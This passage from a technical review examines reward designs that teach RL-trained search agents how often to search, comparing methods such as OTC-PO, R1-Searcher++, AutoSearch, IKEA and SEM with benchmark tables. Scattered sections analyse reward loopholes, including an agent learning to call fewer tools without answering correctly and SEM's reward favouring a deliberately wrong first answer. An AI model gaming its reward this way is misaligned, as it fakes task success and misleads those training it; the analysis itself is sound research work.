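When Search-R1 chose how often to search, it made 2.6 searches per question and got 46.5% right. If it had to make the same number of searches on every question, the flat price would favour one search, which lowers accuracy by 12.5 points, and the gated price would favour two, which lowers it by 3.5 points. So 0.1 is a high price for this agent. At least on average, each extra search helps less than the one before. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found a similar pattern for GPT-5 and two other agents. The number of new facts they found per call fell rapidly over the first three calls, then stayed low and uneven.

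Questions vary widely around this average. In Luo's data, 27.3% of searches came at a point where the frozen model could already give the right answer. On 60 of the 200 questions these searches were merely wasted, but on 10 the agent went on to give a wrong answer. Someone who knew the right answers could have removed a quarter of all searches without changing any result. Some of the early right answers were presumably lucky, so an agent without the answer key could not expect to save as much.

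Luo then trained a 2-billion-parameter judge to stop the agent early. On 800 new questions, it cut searches by just 3.7%, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. Of its 69 early stops, 27 came before a right answer was available. In an earlier trial, a judge trained only to label the evidence as sufficient or insufficient cut searches much more, from 2.6 to 1.4 per question, but accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. Many searches could be dropped, but it is hard to tell from outside the agent which ones.

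### How an agent learns a rule it never computes

A search agent trained by reinforcement learning never calculates *p*(*n*). Training only scores the attempts the agent makes. Here are the four attempts at the fragrance question from the first section, with a price of 0.1 per search and the GRPO formula applied.

| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Flat reward | Score | Gated reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
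| A | 1 | Right | 0.9 | +1.49 | 0.9 | +1.55 |
| B | 6 | Right | 0.4 | +0.30 | 0.4 | +0.20 |
| C | 2 | Wrong | −0.2 | −1.13 | 0 | −0.88 |
| D | 0 | Wrong | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.88 |

With an outcome reward, A and B both scored +1, but under either price the shorter route scores clearly higher. The flat price penalizes attempt D, which answered Houston from memory, less than attempt C, which had found the right singer, while the gated price scores C and D the same. Over many such groups, the flat price teaches the model to answer quickly when it is likely to be wrong.

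Over thousands of questions, these comparisons push the model towards the stopping rule, but only when its attempts at a question differ in how much they search. If all four attempts search exactly once, comparing them can't show what would have happened without a search. The model also can't learn different search habits for questions it can't tell apart.

The GRPO formula also distorts the price. Suppose all four attempts are right, three with one search and one with two. The short attempts each score +0.58 and the long one scores −1.73, whether the price is 0.1 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the price. The same happens under a flat price when all four attempts are wrong, so the attempt with the fewest searches gets the best score however small the price. On questions that the agent nearly always fails, a flat price therefore pushes it to stop searching altogether,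 which is one route to call collapse. Under a gated price, four wrong attempts all score zero, so they don't change the agent's behavior.

Failed attempts are often the long ones. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compared six agents on the same questions. When some agents were right and others wrong, the correct ones made 14 fewer search calls on average. The paper interprets long searching as at least partly a symptom of failure. If so, much of the total charge under a flat price per search falls on attempts that were already going badly.

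Some training methods charge for searches without a penalty term. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods in the same setup. One of them, GiGPO, discounts the final reward for each step between an action and the end of the attempt, so early actions in a long attempt earn less. This works much like a gated price, because a wrong answer has no reward to discount. GiGPO made fewer searches than plain outcome reward in all five comparisons (1.61 per question against 2.13 in one of them). It was more accurate in two and less accurate in three. GiGPO also compares individual steps across attempts, so the discount may not be the only cause of these differences.

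### What happens when the search engine is bad

Under the stopping rule, an agent should search more when its search engine is worse, until the engine is too poor to be worth using. Suppose the model knows nothing about a question, and each search independently has probability *q* of settling it. If searches are free and *q* is above zero, the agent should search until it succeeds, which takes two searches on average at *q* = 0.5 and five at *q* = 0.2. At a flat price of 0.1 per search, the agent should make nearly ten searches on average when *q* is just above 0.1, and none when it is just below.

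Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model four times with an outcome reward and no penalty for searching, changing only the search engine. One engine returned random passages, one was BM25, which matches keywords, and the other two were approximate and exact versions of E5, which matches passages by meaning.

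| Search engine in training | Average accuracy | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 24.1% | Quickly dropped away |
| BM25 | 35.2% | Rose gradually |
| E5, approximate | 37.9% | Moderate |
| E5, exact | 43.0% | Moderate |

One question was which Hells Angel stabbed a man at a 1969 rock concert. The agent trained on random passages didn't search, confused the concert with Woodstock and gave a wrong name. The BM25 agent searched three times, got the same passage about the Rolling Stones twice, and also gave a wrong name. The agent with exact E5 searched once and answered correctly.

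This fits the prediction at both ends, but the rule doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior. When searches are free and useless, the rule favors neither searching nor not searching, yet the agent quickly stopped searching. So searching must have had some drawback. Perhaps the random text made the agent's answers worse, or each extra turn was one more chance to break the required format. Jin and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They also charged nothing for calls, so the experiment can't show how early a price would cause the drop.

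The effect extends beyond small trained models. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced BM25 with a stronger search engine for a range of existing agents. Accuracy rose for all of them, and most of the proprietary models made about one to three fewer search calls.

The standard training setup searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that lacks some of the evidence its questions require. Zhao and colleagues checked the copy against the documents the questions rely on and found some evidence missing for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. The model still got 1,697 of these right at least once, probably mostly from memory. On such questions, training rewards good guesses, and searching is almost useless. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods. Charging for searches on the incomplete copy would teach the agent when to stop searching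 a collection with missing evidence, and the agent would apply the same rule to a more complete one.

### Need is easier to judge than gain

Qinyuan Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the decision to call a tool into need, utility and affordability. Their paper, *To Call or Not to Call*, shares its title with Shi and colleagues' study of calling bias. Need is whether the model falls short on its own, utility is how much the call changes the score, and affordability is whether that change justifies the cost. In the terms used here, need depends on *p*(0), utility is *p*(1) − *p*(0), and affordability compares utility with *a*.

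Seven models answered 500 requests to describe people and things from real chats, with one optional web search per request. Their replies were scored for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the models, with the share of requests on which each one searched in brackets.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
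| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Every model would have done best by searching on only some requests, but none chose those requests well. The last column overstates what a model could achieve, because it takes the better of two results and so includes luck. Still, GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the requests and did no better than if it had never searched.

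Searching lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on 32% of the requests where it already scored high without a search. Part of this is chance, because a high score can only stay the same or fall. But under the rule, a drop is a negative gain, and when the gain is negative the right number of searches is zero, even if they are free.

Qinyuan Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers that predicted need usually beat the models' own judgement. With searches capped at 40% of requests, using these classifiers to choose the requests raised Gemma3-27B's score from 0.67 to 0.71, although the baseline, which kept the model's first calls until the cap ran out, is easy to beat. Classifiers that predicted utility gave small and inconsistent gains. This makes sense, because *p*(0) is a fact about the model, while *p*(1) also depends on what the search engine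 will return.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found the same signal of need in six models. A simple linear readout of a model's internal state, taken before it wrote anything, distinguished tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't far better than the model's own stated reasoning did. Using the readout to steer the models cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. But the researchers built their tasks to fall clearly into one kind or the other, unlike a question that a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 95% chance after a search.

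## How can a reward charge for the number of searches?

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang and colleagues built a reward that falls as the number of tool calls rises. Their method, OTC-PO (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization), has versions for PPO and GRPO, and they tested it on agents that use a search engine and agents that run code.

### A right answer that loses value with each search

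The PPO version multiplies the outcome reward by

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right)$$

where *m* is the number of search calls in the attempt and *c* sets how quickly the reward falls. Wang and colleagues set *c* to the cap on searches, which was 4 in their search experiments. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever *m* is.

| Searches before a right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
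| Reward at *c* = 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

This penalty applies only to correct answers, and its size varies a little from search to search. By the rule in the previous section, the first search is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of a right answer by at least 1.15, and the second only if it multiplies that chance by at least 1.22. An agent with a better than 87% chance of being right from memory should never search. A smaller *c* makes the penalty larger, and at *c* = 1 the first search would halve the reward.

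Multiplying Luo's accuracy curve for Search-R1 on HotpotQA by these rewards gives a rough idea of their effect. The results are 18.5, 29.4, 30.4, 27.0 and 23.5 for zero to four searches, so two searches score slightly higher than one. The 7-billion-parameter agent that Wang and colleagues trained made 1.46 searches per HotpotQA question, which is consistent with this, although Luo's curve is for a different agent.

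Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two terms instead of multiplying them. The model learned to raise its reward by calling fewer tools without getting the answer right. When the terms are added, an immediate wrong guess gets a reward of 0 + 1 = 1, and a right answer after four searches gets only 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Four searches would have to raise accuracy by 50 percentage points to make up for the 0.5 they take off the reward.

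Multiplication doesn't always close this loophole. Many setups give a small reward for correct formatting, and if that reward is included in the product, a wrong but well-formatted answer still earns more with fewer searches. Wang and colleagues accept this because they consider calls that end in a wrong answer wasted, but it brings back some of the incentive to give up on hard questions.

They also argue that the reward doesn't compromise accuracy, because the best possible policies with and without the charge would both be 100% accurate. Real agents don't reach 100% accuracy, and as the previous section showed, a charge can favour memory even when a search would make the answer more reliable.

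### Comparing each attempt with the shortest right one

Even the searches that a question needs lower the PPO reward. For example, an agent that answers a two-step question in two searches gets 0.71. GRPO makes several attempts at each question, so the GRPO version can use the fewest searches among the right answers, *n*, as a reference. The reward for a right answer with *m* searches simplifies to sin(π*m*/(*m* + *n*)) when *n* is 1 or more, and the cosine formula still applies when *n* is 0.

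| Fewest searches among right answers | 0 searches | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | 4 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 2 | | | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 | | | | 1 | 0.97 |

One unnecessary search lowers the reward by 0.13 on a question that needs one search, but by only 0.03 on a question that needs three. In the four attempts at the fragrance question, attempt A found the answer with one search, so its reward is 1, while attempt B used six searches and its reward is 0.43. The GRPO formula turns these rewards into scores of +1.56 and +0.18, almost the same as with a gated penalty of 0.1 per search.

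In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set *n* to the lowest count for each question across all of training, not just the current group. They found this more stable.

### What OTC-PO saved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared them with Search-R1 models of the same size. Each cell shows the change in accuracy (%) from Search-R1 to OTC-PO, with the change in searches per question in brackets.

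| Test set | 3B, PPO | 3B, GRPO | 7B, PPO | 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 40.3 → 35.5 (1.7 → 1.0) | 40.4 → 44.4 (1.4 → 1.0) | 44.9 → 44.6 (3.3 → 1.0) | 39.9 → 44.4 (1.7 → 1.0) |
| TriviaQA | 56.6 → 55.1 (1.6 → 1.0) | 58.7 → 60.8 (1.5 → 1.0) | 59.6 → 62.3 (3.4 → 1.1) | 57.8 → 59.7 (1.7 → 0.4) |
| PopQA | 42.5 → 40.9 (1.6 → 1.0) | 34.5 → 44.1 (1.5 → 1.0) | 42.0 → 42.5 (3.3 → 1.1) | 41.1 → 43.1 (1.8 → 0.7) |
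| HotpotQA | 27.9 → 26.0 (1.7 → 1.0) | 31.2 → 36.5 (1.8 → 1.4) | 38.0 → 38.3 (3.7 → 1.5) | 34.1 → 36.6 (2.1 → 1.0) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.8 → 23.5 (1.7 → 1.1) | 25.7 → 34.1 (2.0 → 1.6) | 32.6 → 36.3 (4.1 → 1.9) | 34.0 → 31.1 (2.5 → 0.9) |
| MuSiQue | 5.1 → 4.5 (1.9 → 1.1) | 8.4 → 12.4 (2.3 → 1.7) | 13.5 → 15.2 (4.3 → 1.9) | 13.0 → 13.0 (2.6 → 1.2) |
| Bamboogle | 6.3 → 6.3 (1.8 → 1.0) | 20.3 → 26.6 (1.9 → 1.5) | 37.5 → 39.1 (3.6 → 1.8) | 20.3 → 25.0 (1.9 → 0.8) |

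The headline saving of 68.3% comes from the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent on Natural Questions, which went from 3.28 searches to 1.04. The baseline figure is unusually high. *AutoSearch* reran Search-R1 at the same size and reports 1.98 searches on Natural Questions, which would make the saving 47%. The original baseline also averages more than four searches on two test sets despite a cap of four, so the count may include queries that never ran.

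Under PPO, the same reward affected the two sizes of model differently. The 7-billion-parameter agent learned to search more on harder questions, making about one search on single-step questions and 1.5 to 1.9 on multi-hop ones, and its accuracy rose on six of the seven test sets. The 3-billion-parameter agent learned to make about one search on both kinds, and its accuracy fell on six of the seven.

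The gains under GRPO are harder to attribute to searching less. The 3-billion-parameter agent improved on every test set, including by 9.6 points on PopQA. But Wang and colleagues note that GRPO training tends to collapse early and that their reward delays this, so part of the gain may come from comparing a stable run with a collapsing one. They also report identical Bamboogle figures for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter GRPO baselines, probably because of a copying error in one of them. In a later test with a 27-billion-parameter model, OTC-PO ended in call collapse.

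They also replaced Search-R1's prompt, which had allowed unlimited searches, with one telling the model to "make every search call count". The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new prompt from that of the reward.

Small changes in overall accuracy also hide larger changes in which questions the agent gets right. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent was right and Search-R1 was wrong on 6.5% of questions, while the reverse was true on 6.9%. Some of that is chance, but some of the new errors probably come from searching too little.

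### A bonus for the shortest route

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for using few searches instead of penalizing the use of many. The model makes 16 attempts at each training question, and only the right answers with the fewest searches earn the bonus. The bonus is twice the variance in the number of searches across the 16 attempts, up to a maximum of 2, compared with 1 for a right answer by itself.

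If every attempt searches equally often, the variance is zero and there is no bonus. If four attempts make one, one, one and two searches, the variance is 0.19 and the three attempts that searched once earn 0.38 extra. If half the attempts make one search and half make three, the variance is 1 and the bonus reaches its cap. The reasoning is that a wide spread shows many of the searches were optional.

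The size of the bonus matters here because Song and colleagues use REINFORCE++, which rescales rewards over the whole batch of questions, so a tiny difference in reward stays tiny. It wouldn't matter in the same way under GRPO, which rescales rewards within each question.

Their 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.61 searches per question on four multi-hop test sets, compared with 2.30 for R1-Searcher, an earlier agent from the same group, and 3.42 for Search-R1. A judge model marked 55.2% of their agent's answers correct, compared with 52.9% for R1-Searcher and 48.6% for Search-R1.

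The bonus accounts for about half of the reduction in searches relative to R1-Searcher. On Bamboogle, R1-Searcher averaged 2.17 searches, while the new agent averaged 1.91 without the bonus and 1.74 with it. On MuSiQue, the averages were 2.61, 2.37 and 2.06. The rest of the reduction comes from other changes to the training. Song and colleagues first trained the model on examples that mix recall with searching, and during reinforcement learning they trained it to reproduce retrieved facts as if from memory.

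### Finding the first right answer within one attempt

The GRPO version of OTC-PO and R1-Searcher++ both learn how many searches a question needs by comparing separate attempts, while *AutoSearch* learns this within a single attempt. After every search, the model writes a provisional answer from what it has found so far. The sufficient depth, *d*, is the number of searches made when this answer first matches the reference answer.

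The searches up to that point earn a total reward of 0.4 − 0.05*d*, and each later search subtracts 0.1. In the three-search trajectory from the first section, the agent has the birthplace after its second search, so *d* = 2. The first two searches earn 0.15 each and the third subtracts 0.1, for a total of 0.20. Stopping after two would have earned 0.30. If no provisional answer is ever right, each search earns 0.025, a small reward for continuing to look. Separate terms reward a right final answer and any search that improves the provisional answer, and penalize repeated retrieval.

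On six test sets, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 48.0% with 1.27 searches per question, and a rerun of Search-R1 averaged 46.8% with 2.36. With 3 billion parameters, the agent averaged 44.3% with 1.36 searches, and Search-R1 averaged 32.9% with 1.52. The paper also reports large gains over HiPRAG, but its 3-billion-parameter reruns of HiPRAG scored 13.1% at best, so low that the training probably failed.

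The 3-billion-parameter agent kept most of its gain in accuracy without the charge for searching, scoring 43.3%, but it made 3.28 searches per question, more than twice as many as Search-R1. The part of the reward for better provisional answers presumably encouraged those searches, so the charge mostly undoes that side effect. With the charge, the agent made about a tenth fewer searches than Search-R1.

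The sufficient depth can't be zero, because the model writes its first provisional answer after its first search. *AutoSearch* therefore trains an agent to stop after one search when one is enough, but not to skip searching altogether. On TriviaQA, its 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.04 searches per question. *AutoSearch* measures over-searching as the share of questions the agent could have answered before its last search, which was 0.5%. But Tang and colleagues' model of the same size answered more than half of TriviaQA's questions without searching.

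### What is the right number of searches?

Wang and colleagues assume that each question has an optimal number of calls for each model, the fewest with which the model reaches a right answer. But as in the previous section, a model has only a probability *p*(*n*) of being right after *n* searches. A right answer with no search may come from recall or from a lucky guess.

Song and colleagues give an example of their agent answering from internal knowledge when asked which court case came first, *Miller v. California* or *Gates v. Collier*. The agent correctly answers *Miller* without searching, but it dates the case to 1968, when the Supreme Court actually decided it in 1973. With only two possible answers, a guess has an even chance of being right. If four attempts guess, at least one will be right 94% of the time. The fewest searches among right answers is then zero, so an agent that looked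 up both dates seems to have made two unnecessary searches.

The harm this does depends on the reward. Suppose looking up both dates gives a right answer 90% of the time. Under the GRPO version of OTC-PO, a right answer after two searches earns 0.71 once the reference has fallen to zero, so looking up the dates averages 0.64, which is still more than the 0.50 for guessing. Under R1-Searcher++, if half the attempts guess and half make two searches, the variance is 1 and a correct guess earns 1 + 2 = 3. Guessing then averages 1.5, which is more than the 0.9 for looking up the dates.

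The minimum number of searches also falls as the number of attempts grows. If a model has a one in ten chance of recalling the answer, at least one of five attempts from memory will be correct 41% of the time, and at least one of 16 will be correct 81% of the time. A minimum kept throughout training, as in OTC-PO, never goes back up.

The estimate can also be too high. If an agent searches at least once on every attempt, no attempt can show that it could have answered without searching. Under both versions of OTC-PO, the 3-billion-parameter agents ended up making almost exactly one search per question on the three mostly single-step test sets. Jin and colleagues' model of that size answered 45.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly without a search engine, so many of those searches were probably unnecessary. R1-Searcher++ has the same problem, since it gives no bonus when all the search counts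 are equal. Some later methods avoid both errors by fixing a reference number of searches for each question in advance.

A single number of searches per question also doesn't suit every model. In the fixed-search experiment in *AutoSearch*, the 14-billion-parameter model did best on Bamboogle with three searches and a 7-billion-parameter model with two, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving up to the largest number tested.

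### Did OTC-PO lose accuracy?

Fang and Sun (2026) criticize OTC-PO in *AdaTIR* for relying on group minimums, which they call biased, and for charging the same on easy and hard tasks. They write that OTC-PO "consistently suffers from performance degradation" and cite a 14.2% drop in accuracy.

The evidence for this is weak. Fang and Sun did not rerun OTC-PO, because its code isn't public. The 14.2% comes from Wang and colleagues' test of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model whose tool ran code. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem. The comparison also allowed OTC-PO three tool calls and AdaTIR only one. The 7-billion-parameter OTC-PO model solved as many problems as its baseline on the 2024 contest and one fewer on the 2025 contest, with less than half as many calls. The 3-billion-parameter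 PPO agent lost accuracy on six search test sets, which is better evidence that the reward can reduce it.

Fang and Sun's method charges for calls only when the answer is right, and only on questions that the model gets right in more than a fifth of its attempts. It also limits the charge relative to the credit for being right, so a long but correct attempt should not end up with a negative score. The method cut calls substantially in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, their 7-billion-parameter model went from 0.83 to 0.02 calls per problem, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%.

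On search questions, the charge reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's searches only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest that they stopped training too early for the charge to matter and that factual questions need outside information more than mathematics needs code. The baseline already made only one search per question, so the model could search less only by skipping the search on some questions.

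### Right answers per call

Wang and colleagues also propose a measure called tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the total number of calls. *AutoSearch* reports the same ratio as "search efficiency". The ratio is appealing because fewer calls and higher accuracy both raise it.

However, productivity is undefined for an agent that never searches, and it grows without limit as the number of searches approaches zero. Wang and colleagues list a 7-billion-parameter model that answers 27.0% of Natural Questions correctly without searching, so its productivity is shown as a dash. If that model made one pointless search per hundred questions, its productivity would be 27, compared with 0.43 for the OTC-PO agent trained with PPO, which answers 44.6% correctly. This happens because the ratio also counts answers the model already knew.

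A more useful measure is how many right answers the extra searches add. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter model gets 24.2% right without searching. The GRPO agent gets 36.6% with 1.0 search per question, and the PPO agent gets 38.3% with 1.46. The GRPO agent has higher tool productivity (0.36 against 0.26), but the PPO agent's additional 0.46 searches add 1.7 percentage points, or 3.7 points per search. The PPO agent is therefore the better choice if the penalty for a search is less than 3.7% of the reward for a right answer, and the GRPO agent is better if the penalty is larger.

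All of these measures count every call equally. *Cost-Aware Retrieval-Augmentation Reasoning Models with Adaptive Retrieval Depth* (2026) instead trains a model with costs based on memory and latency, and the model adjusts how many retrieved documents it takes in. These costs more closely reflect the resources a search uses, but they also tie the training to particular hardware and software.

### Rewards that pay for more searches

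Other researchers have worried about the opposite mistake, an agent that gives up after one bad search or answers confidently without checking. *ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) rewards every search after the first, but only if the agent goes on to give an answer in the required format, so that it can't collect points by searching forever. The answer doesn't have to be right, so an agent could still earn points by repeating searches and then guessing.

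Dao and Le trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about documents from the Apollo 3 mission and corrupted some search results to create failures worth retrying. On a test of only 32 items, the best accuracy was 46.88% (15 correct) with the retry reward and 25.00% (8 correct) without it. Each figure is the peak of a single training run, and accuracy later fell to 0%, by step 450 with the retry reward and by step 700 without it. The experiment shows that rewarding persistence can help early in training, but it gives little evidence of how large or lasting the benefit is.

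Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pangu DeepDiver* that agents trained only on Wikipedia don't learn to search harder when sources are noisy or contradict each other, because many of the training questions can be answered from memory and the search results are clean. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the live web with questions that need searching. If at least one attempt with a search solves a question and no attempt without a search does, the successful attempts earn an extra reward of 1.0.

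This test of need is sensible, but the bonus should do very little under GRPO. It applies only when every right answer in the group involved a search, so every right answer gets the same bonus. Right answers earn 2 and wrong ones 0, which GRPO rescales to the same scores as 1 and 0. The bonus can matter only by making correctness count for more relative to other reward terms, such as the one for correct formatting. The extra searching more likely comes from the outcome reward on questions the model couldn't answer from memory.

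On Shi, Tan and colleagues' own set of web questions, the Qwen-based version of the agent searched more than the model it started from, which was trained on example answers. It made 2.51 rounds of searches and scored 37.6%, compared with 1.85 rounds and 27.9% for the starting model. The number of rounds rose only slightly with difficulty, from 2.34 on easy and medium questions to 2.60 on the hardest. On 300 HotpotQA questions with an English search engine, the agent sent 10.4 queries per question and scored 58.4%, while R1-Searcher sent 2.3 and scored 57.9%.

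## How can an agent learn to answer from what it already knows?

If the agent searches on every attempt at a question, OTC-PO and R1-Searcher++ can't detect whether it already knew the answer. A more direct test is to switch the search engine off and ask the question again.

In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter model which African hip hop group made the album "Donker Mag". When the model could search, it wrote that it was "not immediately familiar" with the title and looked it up. When it couldn't search, it named the right group, Die Antwoord, and the day the album came out. The same model guessed Warren Buffett from memory when asked which investor the Baupost Group had invited to run its hedge fund, but it found the right name, Seth Klarman, with one search.

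A uniform penalty per search discourages both of these lookups equally, although only the first was unnecessary. Several methods therefore make the training signal depend on whether the model can answer the question without searching.

### Learning from labelled examples

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of these methods, used supervised training, in which the model imitates written examples. GPT-4o split more than 3,000 questions into steps, marked each step as one that a model could do from memory or one that needed a tool, and wrote out the reason. The tools were a code interpreter, a search engine and a way to ask the user for missing details. Qian and colleagues then trained models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on these worked solutions.

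Tool calls fell by 24% on average. On questions about facts that change over time, the 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 1.67 to 1.00 and its accuracy rose from 49% to 64%. The weakness is that GPT-4o decided what counted as known, using the same answer for every model. A 70-billion-parameter model knows many facts that a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't, so the same examples will teach either the larger model to search too much or the smaller one to search too little.

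### A reward with three cases

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, moved the idea into reinforcement learning. Their agent, IKEA, gets a reward of −1 if its output breaks the required format. Otherwise the reward depends on whether the answer is right and on the number of searches, *n*:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.6\,(1 - n/3) & \text{right answer} \\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, no search} \\ 0.05 & \text{wrong answer after searching} \end{cases}$$

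The reward for a right answer is 1.6 with no search, 1.4 with one, 1.2 with two and 1.0 with three, the maximum allowed. This part of the reward penalizes searches only when the answer is right, much like OTC-PO. Even if one search would make the agent certain of the answer, answering without searching has a higher expected reward when the agent's chance of being right from memory is above 87.5%.

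The 0.05 reward for a failed attempt that used search encourages the agent to search when it doesn't know the answer. Huang and colleagues kept it far below 0.6 so that the agent wouldn't learn to search all the time, but it can still have a large effect because they train with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each question. Suppose four attempts at a question all fail, two after searching and two without. The rewards are 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0, and the rescaled scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if searching had produced the right answer. Without the 0.05, all four attempts would score zero. If one of the four attempts is right, the 0.05 has almost no effect. It therefore pushes hard towards searching on the questions that the agent always fails. The reward is the same for one search as for three, so it gives the agent no reason to try a second query after the first one fails.

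### Easy and hard questions

Huang and colleagues separated known from unknown questions when they chose the training data; the reward doesn't make this distinction. They had a model try each question several times without searching, called the question easy if any attempt was right and hard otherwise, and trained on equal numbers of both. This is a generous definition of easy. On test questions sorted the same way, the 3-billion-parameter model got only 48% of the easy ones right when asked directly, and 5% of the hard ones.

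They also trained 3-billion-parameter agents with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.4% | 1.07 |
| No 0.05 for wrong answers after searching | 43.2% | 0.89 |
| Reward for right answers only | 48.6% | 1.86 |
| Easy training questions only | 43.3% | 0.49 |
| Hard training questions only | 41.9% | 1.44 |

Two of these averages are probably too low because each seems to include a score entered as a fraction instead of a percentage. The second row has a score of 0.21 on one test set, and the last row has a score of 0.35 on another, where the other versions score between about 17 and 34. Reading these scores as 21% and 35% raises the averages to about 45.8% and 46.2%.

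The full reward cut searches by 42% with almost no loss of accuracy. The prompt can't explain the drop, even though it tells the model that searching zero times is "preferable", because the agent without the extra reward terms still averaged 1.86 searches. Removing only the 0.05 from the reward made the agent search less and get more answers wrong.

The last two rows show that the mix of training questions matters too. An agent trained only on easy questions rarely saw a search help. It stopped searching on many hard questions, and its accuracy on the hard Natural Questions fell from 31.4% to 21.9%. An agent trained only on hard questions did slightly better than the full method on hard questions but worse on easy ones. On the easy questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, it averaged 2.08 searches, and its accuracy fell from 59.4% to 46.1% because searching too much made it miss questions it could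 have answered from memory.

IKEA beat Search-R1 with fewer searches at both sizes, scoring 48.4% against 45.9% at 3 billion parameters and 50.1% against 45.0% at 7 billion. But only one of the four IKEA agents clearly learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. That agent, which had 7 billion parameters and started from an instruction-tuned model, averaged 0.67 searches on easy questions and 1.14 on hard ones. The other three learned to stop after about one search on both. The 0.05 reward may be part of the reason, since one search is enough to earn it.

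### Answer first, then search

*SEM* (Sha, Cui and Wang, 2025) tests the model's knowledge within each attempt. The agent writes an answer from memory, then either stops or searches and writes a second answer. Answers are scored by their word overlap with the reference answer, and a threshold on that score determines whether the first answer counts as right. If the first answer is right, the agent earns its full reward for stopping and nothing for searching. If it is wrong, the reward depends on the second answer.

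The rule has a loophole, because the agent must decide whether to search before it learns whether its first answer was right. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being right from memory and an 80% chance after a search, and that searching never spoils a right answer. If it gives its best guess and stops, it earns 0.4 on average. If it gives its best guess and then searches, it earns a reward only when the search corrects a wrong guess, which also averages 0.4. If it writes a first answer it knows is wrong and then searches, it averages 0.8. So the reward favours a deliberately wrong first answer on any question where searching helps a lot. Sha and colleagues score final answers, which wouldn't reveal this habit.

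The training data combined MuSiQue, to represent questions the model can't answer, with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that it mostly can. The table gives the share of questions on which the trained agents searched.

| Test set | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.77% | 0.11% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.63% | 0.76% |
| HotpotQA | 97.54% | 98.77% |
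| MuSiQue | 97.35% | 97.10% |

The separation is sharp, and the agents kept their accuracy on MMLU, scoring 70.9% at 7 billion parameters and 75.6% at 14 billion. For comparison, a 14-billion-parameter agent trained with the ReSearch method searched on 31% of MMLU questions and scored 75.2%. When asked for 1 + 1, the ReSearch agent looked up "the basic principle of addition".

But MMLU questions look nothing like MuSiQue questions, so an agent can do well by learning that multiple-choice questions don't need a search and that chains of obscure facts do, without learning anything about its own knowledge. The HotpotQA result suggests that this is what happened. Jin and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered 24.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly without searching, so an agent that knew its own limits should have skipped the search on many of them. SEM's agent of that size skipped it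 on 2.5%. The results show that the agent can tell which types of question need a search, but they give little evidence about whether it can tell which questions of the same type need one.

### Trying every question both ways

Tang and colleagues repeat the test throughout training. Their method, SAAS, sorts each question into one of three classes by the results of four attempts without the search engine and four with it:

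- **No search needed.** At least two of the four search-free attempts are right. Each search costs 0.05.
- **Search needed.** No search-free attempt is right, but at least one attempt with the search engine is. Only searches beyond *N*min cost 0.05 each, where *N*min is the smallest number of searches in any right attempt.
- **Undetermined.** Exactly one search-free attempt is right, or all eight attempts fail. Searches cost nothing.

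The penalty applies only to fully correct answers. The rest of the reward is the word overlap between the answer and the reference, up to 1. The table shows the reward for a correct answer, and its middle row is for a question that needs two searches.

| Class | 0 searches | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
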